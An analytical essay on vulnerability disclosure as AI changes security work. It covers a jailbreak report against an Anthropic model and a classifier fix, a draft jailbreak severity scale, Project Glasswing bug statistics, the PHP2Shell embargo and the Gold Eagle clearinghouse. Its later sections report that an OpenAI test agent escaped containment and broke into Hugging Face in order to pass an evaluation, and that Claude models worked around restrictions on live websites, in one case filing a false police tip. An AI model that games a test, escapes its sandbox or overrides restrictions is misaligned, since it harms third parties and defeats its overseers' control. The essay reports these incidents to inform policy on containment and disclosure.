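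An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". According to Kahn, the same source suggested that bringing her in may have inflamed the dispute and helped bring about the controls. That could be true only if Anthropic approached her before the order, as her own post implies. *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*, TechFinitive's interview with her, dates the approach to after the order.

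### Did the classifier fix it?

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When this happens, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This seems to refute the claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour.

The classifier counts as a fix if the word means remediation in the ISO sense, which can be partial. But the model behind the classifier still has the ability. The 99% figure also refers to only one known technique, and people may find others. Anthropic thinks that making any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

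Anthropic largely conceded Moussouris's point about the burden on defenders, acknowledging that the classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". In July she replied that such tasks are the daily work of defence, and that her warning had come true. Anthropic's own categories support her here, since they list secure coding, debugging and the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block.

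Anthropic gave no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so the new classifier's effect on legitimate use remains unknown. Without that rate, the 99% figure means little, because a filter that blocked every request about code would also stop Amazon's technique. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* puts the share of requests that fell back to a weaker model at launch below 5%, but that figure predates the new classifier and would include requests that the safeguards were right to stop.

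Moussouris doesn't give a false-positive rate either. She cites a question about flatulence in bees that set off a filter for biological weapons, but that isn't evidence about coding. She also cites earlier research in which Anthropic judged a prototype classifier impractical because it refused too many harmless queries. That was a different classifier, so the research shows only that the problem is real.

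If we judge Anthropic's classifier as engineers would judge the photo viewer's repair, it works but breaks something else. The company has promised to improve it. So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that no fix was possible, but she was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Her word "only" also implies that attackers lose nothing. That may be true of the simple bugs in Amazon's report, which other models can find, but nobody has shown it for harder ones.

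In her July post, Moussouris says that only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs need to go. This is more moderate than the heading above it, "Self-Limiting Models Are More Dangerous Than No Guardrails".

### The report's route and the ISO sequence

According to Fortune, Amazon began much as ISO/IEC 29147 intends, by reporting to the vendor, but what followed had little to do with the standards. Jassy spoke to the government two days after Fable 5's release, and the order came the next day. The 2014 edition gives vendors seven days to acknowledge a report, so Anthropic could have met that deadline and still lost its model before replying.

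Kahn could not establish why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests. It is also unknown whether Amazon set Anthropic a deadline or agreed that it could tell others. Without these facts, it is hard to tell whether Amazon bypassed Anthropic or had already given up on it.

Under ISO/IEC 30111, the vendor judges how serious a flaw is. Anthropic judged this one minor, but the government considered it a threat to national security. The government also had the power to act on that view, whereas a coordinator in the ISO sense doesn't take products off the market. Many AI vendors exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure policies, so neither side had a settled practice to appeal to.

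The two sides also disagreed about what counted as an adequate fix. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved everything, but that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the changes insufficient and prompted further ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if the safeguards were strong overall but still let this technique through. In that case, the agencies were asking for a fix to one finding, while Anthropic was defending the system as a whole.

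Anthropic has since opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to join a federal vulnerability clearinghouse created by a presidential order of 2 June. Officials would then hear about serious reports through a routine process instead of a phone call from a chief executive.

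### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Soon after the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

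| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Public already, or very easy to find |

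If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale therefore includes the comparison with other tools that Moussouris and the open letter relied on. A government that accepted the scale would have struggled to justify the 12 June order on the jailbreak alone, unless its own tests showed that Fable 5 could do more. Moussouris does not discuss the scale in her July post.

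Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, when no mitigation is available in the near term because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability. Moussouris described the behaviour in Amazon's report similarly, but she took the lack of a fix as a reason to leave the model alone. The two positions are consistent as long as the behaviour is harmless. If a jailbreak were dangerous, the lack of a fix would make it more serious, and her argument from ordinary defensive work would no longer apply.

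A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if a trusted finder keeps it secret than if it is public, which gives finders a reason to report privately. A developer could also make a finding look less serious by keeping it confidential. The draft does not name anyone to decide the score when a developer and a government disagree, as they did in June.

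## AI companies as the party that must disclose: Project Glasswing and the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic received a report in the Fable 5 dispute, but AI companies now also have a lot to report to others. Their models find thousands of flaws in other people's software, and in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into another company's systems. The ISO process suits the software flaws, though nobody designed it to handle so many. It is much less useful to a company whose model has already caused damage.

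### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, covers both efforts. Moussouris also cites results from both, but the falling numbers behind her argument about bottlenecks come only from the open-source scan.

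| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Bugs | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 | |
| Reported to maintainers of 281 projects | 1,596 | 6.9% |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 6.1% |

About 93% of the candidates had not been reported, and 94% of the reported bugs had not been patched, so only 0.4% of the candidates had led to a patch. Most of the unreported candidates had not yet been checked.

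The 1,596 bugs that Anthropic had reported are also not the same as the 1,587 that reviewers had confirmed as real. The reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the candidates that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic had not yet reported many of the bugs they confirmed. It had sent maintainers 1,129 bugs that nobody had vetted, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. If all of those are among the 1,596, reviewers had checked only 467 of the reported bugs before Anthropic sent them. Moussouris overlooks this in July, when she refers to "nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs".

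In her May post for Luta Security, Moussouris takes the drop from 1,596 to 97 as evidence that the bottleneck is the work described in ISO/IEC 30111. She argues that even when AI writes a patch, people have to check that it doesn't break anything. She sees a second bottleneck in getting users to install patches. Telling them to patch faster won't help when the queue is ten times longer, so she recommends exposing fewer systems to attack and getting better at detecting intrusions.

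Anthropic largely agrees about the first bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. But it added that most reports were still within the 90 days its policy normally allows before publication, and that it was probably missing some patches. Of the 97 patches it knew about, 88 had a public identifier or advisory, according to the dashboard text quoted by the security project Openwall (2026). The other nine were silent fixes. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

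Newer figures make the 90-day explanation less convincing. Nearly five months after the launch, Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had reported roughly 2,500 of them, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity's analysis for the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had patched either 8% or 17% of the reported bugs. By then the 90 days had run out, or nearly so, for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches belonged to that first batch, about three quarters of it still had no known patch.

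Some of those reports may not have deserved one. Garrity found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Of the bugs that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

Moussouris goes too far when she says the drop shows the bottleneck "hitting every organization". Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This supports her view that capacity matters, but suggests the shortage is worst where one organisation finds the bugs and another has to fix them. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually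 shift its support from finding bugs to disclosing and fixing them.

Maintainers with too many reports start with the serious ones. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported bugs rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (about 2%). This is reasonable triage as long as the ratings stay correct, but a bug that looks harmless can become dangerous when someone works out how to exploit it.

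### The PHP embargo

This happened to PHP, the scripting language that runs roughly 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 found a weakness, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and work stalled for months, as Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Then researchers using AI built working attacks. The two vulnerabilities involved became known as PHP2Shell.

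| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif, auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, reports the first bug |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz sends its own report |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to attack the same underlying weakness |
| 20 October | The bugs' CVE identifiers leak; PHP brings its release forward by a day; Calif accidentally posts a video of a working attack |
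| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes a version containing the fix |
| 21 October, over six hours later | PHP releases the patches |

The preparations took ten weeks partly because the PHP project publishes source code, which others package for users. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes for the PHP Foundation, described the process in the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The fix had to go through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat before it could reach most servers. Firewall companies also needed time to write rules that would protect sites slow to update, and both they and the distributors had to keep the vulnerabilities secret.

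Moussouris had been through something similar in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and asked her to help gather the companies that had to fix it. The companies released patches that didn't make the flaw obvious, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public. Thirteen days later, a security firm accidentally published the details. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) argues that the same elements were present this time, with AI added. Every extra finder or vendor makes a leak more likely, and she expects many more disclosures of this size as AI helps people audit the same widely used code.

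Her own account also shows that flaws are now harder to keep secret. Kaminsky's stayed secret until the patches were out, but the secret of the PHP flaw got out sooner. She acknowledges that the research community is now too large for anyone to keep it quiet by asking politely. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that after one researcher just mentioned an upcoming PHP flaw, his team used a frontier model to find it the same night. Moussouris concludes that even a hint reveals the secret to people who are skilled enough.

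Lorenc defended the early release by saying that attackers were already exploiting the bugs. He said Chainguard follows coordinated disclosure unless there is evidence of exploitation. He later apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit, and that Chainguard had let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Dusch adds that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

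Both sides may have been right about the facts. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the bugs four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and an attacker could have had a private exploit that the Foundation never saw. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 also allowed an early advisory once attacks had begun. But that exception was for warning users in general, and Chainguard's early release mainly protected its own customers. If Lorenc had evidence of attacks, it would have been better to press PHP to release the patch to everyone at once.

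Lorenc's experience could support the more radical conclusion that AI has made long private embargoes unworkable. Several teams found these bugs independently within weeks, so attackers might also have found them. But the embargo held for almost all of the ten weeks, and *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the feared wave of mass hacks was largely averted. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) similarly describes the process as in some ways a model until it broke down at the end.

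A much shorter embargo would also have left less time to fix the flaw properly. Dusch said that the faulty pattern could occur in many places, and missing one would mean another release. Even ten weeks wasn't enough to catch everything. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them due to an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. The case for shorter embargoes is still strong when several finders discover the same bug, but distributors need time to package the fix, which limits how short an embargo can be. It would help if everyone agreed beforehand what evidence of attacks justifies an early release, and who decides.

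### Gold Eagle

Calif, Wiz and OpenAI all reported the same weakness within six weeks. The US government wants to reduce such duplication through Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that Anthropic promised to join after the Fable 5 dispute. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans what, check the findings and help decide which fixes come first.

Moussouris welcomes it, with reservations, in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, published in July. She thinks a clearinghouse that removed invalid and duplicate reports before they reached maintainers could be very useful. But it can coordinate only its own participants, and other researchers will keep reporting directly to maintainers. It also can't set priorities that suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency alike. And a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be an obvious target for hackers.

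Her main objection is again about capacity. She compares a disclosure programme without internal processes to "an organism without a digestive system", and criticises joint guidance from American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies for leaving out ISO/IEC 30111. She wants Gold Eagle to measure how quickly organisations fix bugs before and after it starts, so that people can tell whether it helped. She also wants governments to fund open-source maintainers, consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws in their software, and require companies that profit from open-source code to help pay to maintain it.

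The money would probably help more with the Glasswing backlog than another place to send reports. Moussouris counts three private efforts that had started within a month and overlap with Gold Eagle: one from the Linux Foundation, one from Chainguard, and one from IBM with Red Hat.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 the model host Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered any public models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure*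 (2026) that it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

According to Luta Security's *OpenFace*, which Moussouris published on 22 July, OpenAI confirmed that an agent running on its most advanced models had breached Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape its test environment and reached the internet through another machine on OpenAI's network. It was trying to pass the test and targeted Hugging Face because the solution was there.

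Hugging Face, the victim, detected the breach and told the public before OpenAI, the company responsible, came forward. Moussouris complains that OpenAI took several days to own up and needed the victim's announcement to do it. She doesn't establish when OpenAI first knew. Either its monitoring failed and its staff learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement, or they knew earlier and kept quiet.

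Moussouris says that AI laboratories and government evaluators need to be able to contain and monitor the models they test, and to notify affected parties when one gets out, preferably before it harms anyone. She wants the US government to work with the laboratories on detecting escapes and on containment that matches a model's abilities. She also wants notification to be mandatory "when anything escapes the labs". Her post doesn't set a deadline or define an escape.

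This goes well beyond the standards she coauthored, because a breach notice has a different purpose from a vulnerability report. Keeping a bug secret while engineers prepare a patch can protect users. Once an agent has broken in, the harm has begun, and delaying notice leaves stolen credentials working for longer. The victim also needs different information from a vendor, which needs to know how to reproduce a bug. Hugging Face needed to know what the agent had done and taken, and had to reconstruct this from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI operated the agent, so it could probably have helped.

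An AI company also has less incentive to report its own agent's break-in than an outside researcher has to report a bug. The researcher can expect some credit, while the company is admitting fault and may invite a lawsuit. This is a good argument for making the notice compulsory.

Finally, the incident involved more than one flaw. Hugging Face could repair its dataset system, and whoever maintains the software that failed to contain the agent could repair that software. The ISO process can handle both, since they are ordinary vulnerabilities. But neither repair changes a model that will break into a company to get the answer to a test. Only OpenAI can change the model. A reporting system such as FLARE-AI could at best record the behaviour and alert other developers to it.

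Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Moussouris cites this as a reason not to tighten safeguards on public models. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

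### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic soon disclosed incidents of its own. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

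In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

Luta Security's *Insights* page, which lists Moussouris's posts, has nothing on Anthropic's report as of 27 October, so applying her demands to the report is an inference. Anthropic did disclose what had happened, which is the last of her demands. It did worse on containment and monitoring. The models could reach real websites, and the police complaint suggests that Anthropic took weeks to notice at least one of the results.

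The Philadelphia case also shows how hard it would be to write the rule she wants. A deadline that starts when a laboratory discovers an incident gives it no reason to look harder, so a notification rule also needs a monitoring requirement. It needs a threshold too, because if laboratories had to report every stray form submission, the recipients could end up with the same sort of backlog as open-source maintainers. But a laboratory isn't well placed to judge what counts as minor. Anthropic, unlike the police, couldn't know what a false tip might do to a murder investigation. It would be safer to notify the affected organisation promptly even when the harm looks small, and to save detailed investigations for serious cases.

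The police also had no bug to fix, so there was no vulnerability to report. As far as the published accounts show, their website accepted a tip from the public, as it was meant to. The fault lay entirely in the model's conduct and Anthropic's supervision of it.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and therefore doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate these models only once they were on the market, not during testing.
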